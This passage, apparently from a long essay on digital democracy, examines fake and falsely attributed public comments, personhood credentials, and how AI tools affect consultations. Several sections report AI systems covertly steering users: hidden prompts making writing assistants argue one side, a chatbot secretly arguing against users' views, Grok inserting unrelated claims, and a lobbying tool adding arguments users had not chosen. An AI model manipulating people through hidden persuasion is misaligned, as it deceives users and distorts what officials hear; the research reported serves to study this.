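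Public intrusion tests have similar limits. In July 2026 Swiss Post put a copy of its system online again, and more than twice as many hackers took part as the year before. Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reports that none broke into the ballot box. This is much better evidence than the hurried Washington test, but a test on a copy of the server does not cover voters' own computers or the three USB sticks used in a cantonal office. Publishing the code and offering a permanent reward for finding flaws has probably done more than these tests. In 2022 Reversemode reported that a malicious USB key could run an attacker's commands inside the system, and Swiss Post has since closed that route.

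### Rules that other platforms could borrow

Several of the Swiss rules need no cryptography, so a council or ministry could apply them to a consultation platform. It could publish the code and any instructions it gives to a language model, and pay people who find faults. It could let an outside body choose examiners to inspect both the software and the office that runs the platform. Permission to run the platform could expire, as Swiss licences do, so that somebody has to decide to renew it.

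A cap on participation is harder to apply to consultations, because limiting how many people may comment would defeat their purpose. An institution could instead limit how much it relies on the software, for example by using it at first only for consultations small enough for staff to read in full. Consult is expected to reach every British department in 2027, while online voting in Switzerland has reached under 4% of the electorate after 22 years. The lower stakes of consultations justify some of that difference in speed, but a consultation on abolishing a regulator is not a low-stakes trial.

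The simplest rule is to keep another way of taking part and to test the equipment early enough that people can still use that alternative. Basel-Stadt found the fault in its equipment three days before the vote, too late to post a ballot to another continent.

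## Are the people taking part real, and did they agree to speak?

A Swiss canton posts one set of voting papers to each person on its voter roll, so anyone who wanted a thousand extra votes would have to add a thousand invented people to the roll or steal a thousand real people's papers. A ministry that invites comments has no roll, because anyone may have something useful to tell it, including companies, foreigners and children. Petition organisers collect signatures from anyone willing to sign, and officials check the names against the electoral roll afterwards. This catches invented people but not a collector who copies down his neighbours' names.

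Without a roll, one attacker can pose as many people, which is called a Sybil attack. In 2002 John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved that a network cannot in practice rule out the attack unless a central authority vouches for people's identities, because one attacker with enough computers looks just like many separate people.

Sending a comment in a real person's name without her consent is a different problem, because an official who looks her up will find her, and she may be on the roll. Only she can tell the official that she didn't send the comment, and she usually doesn't know about it.

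### Net neutrality, 2017

Invented participants and the use of real people's names without their consent were both problems when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

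Both sides of the net neutrality debate produced fake comments. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 49 cents each. One college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student invented people, while the industry's contractors used the names of real ones. Two marketing firms that were supposed to recruit supporters each made up responses for 1.5 million consumers instead, The Independent reported, and a third supplied more than 840,000.

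The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three other contractors paid $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited earnings. Six years after the fraud, the three firms in the Independent's report paid a total of $615,000, or about 16 cents for each person whose name they supplied. Insurance Journal (2023) also covered that settlement.

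Investigators could spot many of these comments because nobody had tried hard to disguise them. About 7.75 million, probably the student's, came from disposable email addresses linked to one website. Only about 800,000 of all the comments were neither form letters nor computer-written. Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* warned in 2021 that AI would soon write fakes that looked genuine. Language models can now give every invented person a different story and style, so software that groups identical comments no longer catches them.

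### The vaping consultation, 2023

In October 2023 the British health department asked the public about raising the age of sale for tobacco and restricting vapes. It received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 (76%) as the work of bots. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that these responses did not follow the path a person would take through the form. Many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses. Among the 27,921 remaining responses, 79.6% of those that answered the question on restricting disposable vapes agreed with restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know.

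Suppose that nobody had noticed. The government did not publish how many people answered that question, so assume for simplicity that all 27,921 did. Over 99.9% of the bots disagreed with restrictions, so count them all as disagreeing:

| | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine responses | 22,225 (79.6%) | 5,026 (18%) | 670 (2.4%) |
| Flagged responses | 0 | 90,835 | 0 |
| All counted together | 22,225 (18.7%) | 95,861 (80.7%) | 670 (0.6%) |

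Responses would have gone from four to one in favour to four to one against. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath, who studied the episode for the journal *Tobacco Control*, found that 81.3% disagreed. The small gap between these figures makes sense if about 1,100 genuine respondents skipped the question, as the form allowed.

The department's controls caught this attack, but it was an easy one to catch. About 17,200 extra "disagree" answers would have produced a tie, and the attacker sent more than five times that number. Ten thousand answers, spread over the eight weeks and sent from varied addresses, would have cut support from 80% to 59% and might have passed for ordinary public doubt.

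The Guardian went further than the evidence when it described the senders as AI bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of the study, reports that the flagged entries contained only ticked boxes, with no written answers, and that 90,833 of them answered the same three questions. A short form-filling script could have done this without AI, even in 2003. Maani and Gilmore don't state what technology was involved and could not establish who was behind it, though they think the scale and consistency suggest a coordinated campaign.

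The researchers could not check whether the flagged responses were fake. The department first refused to release the full set of responses because of the cost. It then withheld the technical records, such as where each response came from, under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. The researchers received only a summary table and a file of the answers. So the public has to trust the department, which proposed the restrictions and discarded 90,835 responses, nearly all of which opposed them.

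The department was probably right to discard the 90,833 responses, because it is hard to imagine that many people independently choosing the same three questions out of dozens and leaving every text box empty. It also published results that it cannot have liked. For example, 47.2% opposed extending flavour restrictions to nicotine-free liquids and 40.9% supported it. Still, a less honest department could use the same procedure to delete responses from real critics, and nobody outside would be able to tell. The department could have let an independent examiner see the technical records in confidence, as the Swiss do with their voting systems.

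Removing fakes doesn't make the remaining responses representative of the public. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of the individuals who replied but 8.7% of the population. The 79.6% figure applies only to the people who chose to answer.

### Real people who did not approve the words

The vaping bots claimed to be nobody in particular. Recent campaigns in California have raised a harder question, because the names belonged to residents.

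In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 comments had opposed the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that they came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written anything. In 2026, at least 85 emails about the Bay Area's water-heater rule went out under residents' names, and people named as senders denied approving them.

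Three denials are too few to establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Some people forget that they clicked a button on a campaign page months earlier, and others may be embarrassed to admit it. It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result of the vote, since the gas industry and many local officials opposed the rules anyway. But the denials show that the district could not rely on the names, which its staff discovered only after they asked.

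Officials can check for consent with little work by asking a random sample of senders. If 5% of the comments in a large campaign lacked the person's approval, officials who reached 60 randomly chosen senders would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. They would need to ask by post or phone, using details from an independent source, and should do so before the board votes. An email to the address on the comment may go to the forger, as it would have for those 7.75 million disposable addresses.

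If a resident denies submitting a comment, nobody can settle the dispute, because she can't prove that she didn't click and the campaign company may have only its own log to show that she did. A council could reduce this problem by sending a receipt to each person named as the sender of a comment, with a simple way to withdraw the comment. Banks similarly notify customers about payments.

Sometimes the person agreed to speak, but not to everything. The European Commission received about 88,000 replies in a month to a consultation on tobacco laws, when similar consultations usually attract fewer than 1,000. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), Dutch journalists analysed more than 65,000 of the replies and judged that AI had written about 22,500, mostly through a tool from the tobacco company Philip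 Morris International. The committee is a French campaign group that opposes the company, but the journalists work for Dutch public broadcasters.

Users entered whether they smoked and what mattered to them, and the tool wrote a reply in the first person. Only one of the eleven concerns they could choose from favoured stricter rules. The company's name appeared only in small print. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected.

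These respondents were real, and most of them probably did oppose the new rules. People have always signed form letters that someone else wrote. In the British consultation on plain cigarette packets, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns. An official can recognise a campaign when she sees thousands of identical postcards, but if each reply is worded differently, she may think that thousands of people arrived at the same view independently.

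### A comment is not a vote

How much this matters depends on how officials use the numbers. In the United States, federal agencies aren't supposed to count comments as votes. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to publish a proposed rule, let people submit "data, views, or arguments", and consider the relevant points. Courts also require agencies to respond to comments that raise significant issues. One engineer who finds a mistake in an agency's cost estimate can therefore force it to respond, while a million people who write only "I oppose this" have raised a single point that is of little use to the agency.

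Michael Herz, in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that the alarm over the FCC's fake comments was overdone. A false vote does damage because it counts as much as a real one, but a comment's value depends on its contents. He writes that "it is impossible to fake a useful comment", whoever signed it. He still thinks agencies should remove false names where they can do so without discouraging real people. Counting comments would also be a bad way to measure opinion even if every one were genuine, because commenters are not typical of the public. The FCC likewise answered that the content mattered, not the signatures, and repealed the rules.

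Herz is right about the law, and his argument holds for a comment whose reasoning officials can check. It is weaker when the value of a comment depends on who wrote it. If a comment from a nurse reports that a certain kind of bed rail is injuring patients on her ward, but the nurse does not exist, the comment is not evidence, however well it is written. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made this point in its 2021 recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Inventing a convincing nurse took some effort in 2017, but a language model can now produce a thousand, with plausible details about each one's ward.

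Some evidence also suggests that the number of people who raise a concern influences agencies, whatever the law requires. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from Devin Judge-Lord's study of public pressure campaigns, reports that agencies are more likely to address a concern about fairness when more people raise it. This isn't necessarily improper, since a concern that many people share may well be more important, but an attacker could exploit it. Boards like the one in southern California are even more vulnerable, because most of their members are local politicians who have reason to care how many constituents are angry.

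The total number of comments on a proposed rule can attract a lot of attention, as it did in the 2026 dispute over research grants. The White House budget office proposed a rule that would let political appointees decide which research the government funds. On 9 July, Eos, a magazine published by the American Geophysical Union, reported more than 98,900 comments. When the comment period closed on 13 July, the official website, Regulations.gov, showed 496,769 comments, of which just over 50,000 were public, according to McKenzie (2026) of the American Institute of Physics. News organisations reported half a million comments.

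*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (presentofcoding, 2026) argued that the true number was probably close to 50,000. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, and the website added that number to the total without checking it. To demonstrate this, the bloggers submitted a comment claiming to represent 999,999 people on a notice about wilderness land that had 310 comments. The next day the counter showed more than a million. They also found no sign of a backlog of 450,000 in the pattern of arrivals and postings. Nobody has identified a submission that inflated the count for the grants proposal, so this is a strong inference but not a proof. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, has since closed the loophole.

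The smaller number would not have changed the balance of opinion. Tech Policy Press analysed about 51,000 of the posted comments and found that 94% opposed the rule. Only about 16% were form letters, and nearly nine in ten of the supportive comments came from one organised campaign. Opponents therefore had a good case without the half-million figure, which was easy for the rule's supporters to attack.

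Published comments on federal rules rose from an average of 46,000 a year in 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016 to 2025, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). A small number of controversial rules account for most of the growth. Marcum and Paine, who used to read such comments as federal officials, warn that high totals can hide the few submissions that would improve a rule.

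In its 2021 recommendation, the Administrative Conference advised agencies to flag comments that they know a computer wrote, and to let people ask for the removal of comments sent in their names, even after the deadline. It also suggested that agencies might post a single example of a set of identical comments, as long as people could still check that theirs had arrived. It expressly left open how much weight, if any, the number of comments should carry. On 26 October 2026 the Conference published a new request for views on how agencies process public comments, which will presumably attract some comments from invented people.

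Numbers matter much more on platforms that work by counting responses. In a typical Polis conversation of 332 people, someone who added 100 fake accounts would control 23% of the participants. If those accounts voted alike, they could form their own group and block any statement they voted against from counting as common ground, which requires support from every group. Herz's argument doesn't help here, because a click has no content beyond the vote itself. Software that reports how many written replies raise each topic has the same weakness.

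### Checking identity

To block automated responses, a website can limit how many it accepts from one internet address or set a puzzle meant to be hard for machines, though AI systems have become good at these puzzles. Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger screening but accept that such measures only make an attack harder. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier against bots makes it harder for real people to take part.

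A government could go further and require an official login, which Estonia could easily do with its national identity cards. This would stop people from inventing participants or using other people's names, unless they had a stolen card. But it would exclude people without papers and frighten off others who have good reason not to give the state their names. A consultation on housing conditions, for example, would lose some of its best evidence if illegal tenants were afraid to answer.

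An institution could accept every response but report the verified and unverified ones separately. If 80% of verified respondents favoured a restriction and 90% of unverified ones opposed it, officials would know to investigate the difference. They could still read an anonymous tenant's account of damp and inspect the building.

Judge-Lord, who replied to the blog post about the grants rule, would put the responsibility on organisations by letting only registered ones upload comments in bulk, perhaps by giving a tax number. When he checked attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent 100 or more people, he found inflated numbers only from groups that weren't legitimate organisations. Established organisations have a reason to be honest because they want agencies to trust them. The net neutrality campaign is a serious exception. The broadband industry had plenty of reputation to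 lose, but it apparently didn't check the work of the contractors it hired, who invented supporters.

### Proof that someone is a person

Personhood credentials are meant to show that a participant is a real person without revealing which one. A 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues sets two requirements. The issuer, such as a government office, must give each person at most one credential. Nobody, including the issuer, should be able to use the credential to trace what a person does or link her activity across websites.

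The arithmetic from the three-vote election shows how both are possible. Suppose Ann's credential contains a secret number, 3, and every website has a public number. The council's is 2, so her phone gives the council 2³, which is 8. The hospital's is 13, so her phone gives the hospital the remainder when 13³ is divided by 23, which is 12. If Ann comments to the council twice, it sees 8 both times and knows that the same person has returned. With realistically large numbers, the council and the hospital can't tell that 8 and 12 belong to one person. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the 8 comes from a valid credential without revealing the 3.

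This would have stopped the college student, and it requires much less information than an official login. But someone still has to decide who gets a credential. An issuer could give extra ones to its friends, just as the organiser of a blockchain vote could add invented voters. If there are several issuers, a person may collect a credential from each. People may also lose their credentials when they lose their phones.

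The credential shows that there is a person but not that she is speaking for herself. The clearest evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that gave each person who could prove they were human one account, one vote and regular payments in its own currency. Everyone had to log in at the same moment, wherever they were in the world, and solve a set of picture puzzles in a few minutes. They didn't have to give their names or have their faces scanned. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, and the person had to choose the order that told a sensible story. Since nobody could solve two sets at once, one person could hold only one account.

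The test worked more or less as its designers intended, but operators got around it by recruiting real people, paying them to take it, and keeping control of their accounts and most of the rewards. Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues, who studied the project, called these operators puppeteers. A small number of them came to control a large share of the network. A check for duplicates would have found none, because a different person had solved the puzzles for each account.

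A personhood check would have made the vaping consultation more expensive to attack. An attacker would have needed about 17,200 people to produce a tie, which would have cost £86,000 if each accepted £5 to lend a credential for an afternoon. That is too much for a student with a grievance, who would have needed tens of millions of pounds to send 7.7 million comments at the same rate, but it is not much for a tobacco company. Paying people also carries a risk that using a script does not, because thousands of them would know about the scheme and any of them could tell a journalist.

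The methods that protect voters from vote buyers could also help here. With TRIP, a recruit could sell the operator a fake credential that didn't count. But people have to visit a registration booth to get TRIP credentials, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to comment on vapes.

### Choosing the participants

An institution can choose whom to ask instead of checking everyone who turns up. It draws names at random from a register, as courts do for juries, and invites those people to answer a survey or join a citizens' assembly. Invented people would not be invited, because they are not on the register. Deliberative polling combines a random sample with time to learn about the issue, and Herz describes it as the opposite of a comment period in both respects.

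Random selection also makes it much more expensive to bribe participants. Suppose a city with 200,000 adults draws a panel of 100. An attacker who tried to control 20 seats by bribing people in advance would have to bribe about 40,000, because he wouldn't know who would be picked. Once the names are known, he needs to bribe only 20. The city should therefore keep the names private until the panel has finished, but still prove that the draw was fair. To do this, it could publish a hash of the numbered register before the draw and then take the random numbers from a public lottery.

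Random selection has its own distortions. Often only a few percent of the people invited to an assembly accept, and those who do tend to be more educated and more interested in politics. Organisers correct for this with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education, but they can't set a quota for willingness to take part. An official who runs the draw could also cheat. A panel of 100 will probably also leave out people with relevant knowledge, such as a shopkeeper who knows why a ban on disposable vapes would be hard to enforce.

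For that reason a random sample can't replace an open invitation, but it can measure opinion, which open consultations do badly. The British government already had some figures of this kind. Its response to the vaping consultation cites a poll by YouGov and the charity Action on Smoking and Health in which 74% of adults in Great Britain supported restrictions on how shops display vapes. The poll question was slightly different from the consultation's, and the campaigning charity helped to pay for the poll. Even so, if the department had missed the bots, the poll would have given it a reason to doubt that four in five people opposed restrictions.

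## What if the citizen's own AI assistant changes the message?

A person can be real, eligible and willing to speak, and still send a comment that doesn't reflect what she thinks. Suppose the resident whose town wants to close a road to cars types "I'm worried about the road closure" into a chatbot and asks for two paragraphs to send to the council. She reads the result, thinks it is better written than anything she would have come up with, and submits it.

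The attack on OmniBallot, which sent a vote for Baker while the screen showed Adams, would fail here because the resident's screen shows the words the council will receive, and she can check them by reading.

But the resident has less to check the text against than a voter does. A voter chooses Adams before she touches her phone, so the Benaloh challenge can test the phone's ballot against that choice. The resident started with one sentence of worry, and the assistant supplied the reasons. If it wrote that the closure would hurt local shops when she was thinking of her mother's hospital appointments, she may approve the text anyway, because the shops matter too. The council then never hears about the appointments, which it could only have learned about from her.

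Some kinds of help from an AI assistant are harder for a citizen to check than others. If the assistant shortens her letter, it may leave out the point she cared about, even if every remaining sentence is true. If it translates her Portuguese into English that she can't read, she won't be able to spot a mistranslation. An AI agent that fills in and submits the form for her may never show her the text.

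An attacker can also use an assistant to reach many people at once. Malware has to infect phones one by one, but most chatbots run on a company's servers, where one change to their hidden instructions affects every user.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early experiment with GPT-3, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested endings to their sentences, which they could accept with the tab key. Hidden prompts directed the model to argue to one group that social media was good and to the other that it was bad.

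People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's side. Afterwards, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

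Some of the same researchers published two more experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions that favoured the tests shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. Telling participants about the bias did not help, either beforehand or afterwards. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social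 issues*.

These results are a problem for any safeguard that relies on people reading a text before they send it, because the assistant may have changed both the text and the opinion they compare it with. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw.

The researchers built these assistants to take one side, which most commercial assistants presumably do less consistently, and the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects. Changing your mind after reading a good argument is part of deliberation, but members of a citizens' assembly can see who is making an argument and hear somebody answer it, while the writers in these experiments mostly didn't know that anyone was arguing with them.

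Since warnings failed, it may help more to have people write down their thoughts before they use AI. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist on the research team, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after doing so. A council could ask people for rough notes first, in any language, and store them with the polished version. The notes would be the equivalent of the voter's original choice. If the resident later complained that the assistant had dropped her mother's appointments, an official could check the notes. Her opinion could still drift once the AI began making suggestions, but the notes would preserve what she thought beforehand.

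### Open and hidden persuasion

An assistant can also change a citizen's view in conversation before she writes anything. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders of increasing skill. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved participants' ratings, compared with an unrelated chat.

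| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

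The AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while talking to a canvasser raised it by less than 7p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for an election months away, but less so for a consultation, where someone can discuss a proposal with a chatbot and send her comment the same evening, when the effect is strongest.

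In those experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

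Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The hidden argument did produce a small shift, of 0.034 standard deviations, in a combined measure of three questions.

The covertly persuasive chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the app to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded.

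Even with this restraint, users rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is the main reason the experiment makes hidden steering less worrying. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the steering easier to catch. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the New York Times soon reported it. Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors can look for it by asking the same questions regularly. An audit from newly created accounts could still miss a chatbot that steered only the residents of one district, much as malware might leave alone the people who are likely to check.

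The reassurance is weaker for consultations, because a person who asks for help with a comment has raised the topic herself. In a side experiment closer to her situation, the same team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to favour it or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden argument and nearly half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that a slanted assistant is a small danger to public opinion in general and a larger one to the few people who use it to write to their government.

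### What voters gain

A chatbot can also inform people by supplying facts quickly. Before California's November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 voters either the 144-page official voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide (*BallotBot*). Everyone then answered questions about one of the proposals.

On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, the chatbot cut the error rate from 24.3% to 10.6% and saved about seven seconds per question. It also cut the share of these answers that people got wrong but felt sure about, from about 25% to 11%. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on easy questions. People who had it spent 80% longer looking into questions they had posed themselves.

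The gains had disappeared a week later, when both groups scored the same without either source to hand. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people voted or which way. This is partly good news, since a tool that informed people while pushing them towards one side would be worrying, but the estimates of which way people voted were too imprecise to rule out a modest push.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a test with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI guide built on nonpartisan data chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used their usual sources. According to recent surveys, 10 to 15% of Americans already use general chatbots to learn about elections, and these chatbots can give made-up or out-of-date information.

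Both guides relied on known sources, so an outsider could compare their answers with the originals. A council could offer the same kind of tool with its road plan. An assistant may help people comment who would otherwise stay silent because they struggle with written English or have never read a planning document. Losing their comments would distort public input more than some borrowed phrasing would.

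### Delegates that answer for people

Some researchers want AI to speak for people when they are absent, because nobody has time to study hundreds of proposals. Their programs, which supporters call digital twins or delegates, use information about a person to predict what she would say.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested the idea on 267 people who, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained several language models on data from half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, the models also beat a simple rule that assumes people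 always prefer their own side's proposals.

A delegate that is right 77% of the time would get four or five of every twenty choices wrong. Those mistakes might matter little in a large group if they cancelled out. Suppose that 60% of a town supports a proposal and everyone leaves the vote to a delegate:

| Delegates' mistakes | Wrong about supporters | Wrong about opponents | Overall accuracy | Support the delegates would report |
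|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 23% | 23% | 77% | 55% |
| Leaning one way | 30% | 10% | 78% | 46% |

The leaning delegates are slightly more accurate overall, but they turn a majority into a minority. The Brazilian models also made uneven errors. They predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group.

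The models worked better when they supplemented a small sample. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding one model's predictions raised this to about 75%. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which studied AI standing in for people who abstain, found that inaccurate predictions affect some voting methods less than they affect majority voting.

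Detailed information about a person improves a model's predictions of her answers only slightly. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, and models given only basic facts such as age, income and party scored 0.746. The twins were clearly better at telling individuals apart, but the correlation between a person's answers and her twin's averaged only 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for the simpler models. Newer models may do better.

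*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) put AI delegates on a public website. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and then joins debates and writes opinions in her name, often without asking her first. In one debate, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions varied more when the delegate had interviewed the user about the topic, but there were only 33 such opinions.

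Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email invites them to, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have looked and been satisfied. Still, a checking rate near 9% does much less good here than in an election, where a few voters who check can alert everyone to an attack that changed a thousand votes. A user who corrects her agent repairs only her own opinion, and she must find and edit the agent's earlier contributions to similar debates one by one.

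Who owns a delegate's model matters too. The models in the Brazilian experiment depended on private companies, investors and, in one case, the government of Abu Dhabi. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* argues that competition reduces the risk of manipulation because people can switch. Switching would help less against a habit that all the models share than against one dishonest supplier. The Habermolt results may be evidence of such a habit, since agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike.

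### Real people, supplied words

A campaign can also write messages for its supporters to send. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends an instruction, such as "oppose the tax bill", through an app. An AI writes a different message for each supporter, in a style that can imitate her own posts, and she publishes it under her own name.

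Companies already sell parts of this. Act.IL, an app that closed in 2022, organised civilians to spread political messages. The company Greenfly advertises that clients can "synchronize an army of advocates". LogiVote, which writes a unique comment for each user to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues rely partly on sales material and did not measure whether such campaigns change anyone's mind, so their paper is better evidence that these tools exist than that they persuade people.

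Rules against bots miss these campaigns, and a personhood credential would too, because every account belongs to a real person who chose to post. An official who telephoned a sample of senders would also miss them, since the senders would all confirm that they had agreed. The campaigns conceal that thousands of apparently separate opinions have one author, as with the Philip Morris tool in the European tobacco consultation.

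Such tools could help a tenants' group with no money be heard alongside companies and parties, which can already pay for professional writers. The group's members would be saying something they believe. But they may stop thinking about what they post and simply approve whatever the organiser wants that day. Which is more likely probably depends on whether members can influence the instruction, and an outsider can't tell that from the posts.

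Kunst and colleagues would regulate the organisers instead of the individual posts. They propose treating the companies behind these apps like political action committees, the American groups that must disclose their campaign funding, and giving researchers access to platforms' data. More simply, a consultation could ask each respondent whether an organisation had supplied her text or the tool that wrote it. Dishonest campaigns would tell people to answer no, but any supporter who received that instruction could report it. Officials could then read the 3,000 replies from one tool together, as they already do with identical postcards, and look for anything the tool could not have known.

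## Can people check that an AI summary counted what they said?

Suppose the resident wrote her comment on the road closure entirely herself, and the council received it along with 9,999 others. A language model sorts them, and the councillors read a four-page summary. The three voting checks have equivalents for text. Her comment should be submitted as she meant it, stored as she submitted it, and reflected in the summary as it was stored.

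A participant can mostly check "submitted as meant" by reading her comment before she sends it, although an AI assistant may have changed what she thinks. To let people check "stored as submitted", the council can publish the comments, or a list of their hashes where people need privacy, and send each person a signed receipt, as an election authority could for encrypted ballots. Organisers may have good reasons to remove duplicates or abuse, so the list should show every removal and the reason for it.

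"Reflected as stored" is much harder to check because a summary, unlike a vote count, has no single correct version. A check can show at most that a fair reader might have written the summary. In voting, software independence means that a hidden software fault can't change the result undetectably. For summaries, it would require people to read at least some of the comments themselves.

Some platforms already face this problem. Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere found in *AI in Deliberative Democracy* that six of the 12 deliberation platforms that answered a survey used AI, most commonly for automated reporting.

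### Polis and the arithmetic of clicks

Polis avoids much of the difficulty by asking people to click agree, disagree or pass on statements. It records these votes as 1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software finds the two directions in which the rows differ most, uses them to place each participant on a flat map, and groups people who are close together. It repeats this as new votes arrive.

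To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose 100 people have formed two groups:

| Statement | Group A (60 people) | Group B (40 people) | Total who agree | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the road permanently | 54 (90%) | 10 (25%) | 64 | 0.225 |
| Close the road at weekends | 39 (65%) | 24 (60%) | 63 | 0.39 |

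Permanent closure has one more supporter, but weekend closure ranks higher as common ground. Polis also makes a small adjustment so that a statement with only two votes can't get a perfect score. Anyone with the exported votes can redo these calculations on a laptop.

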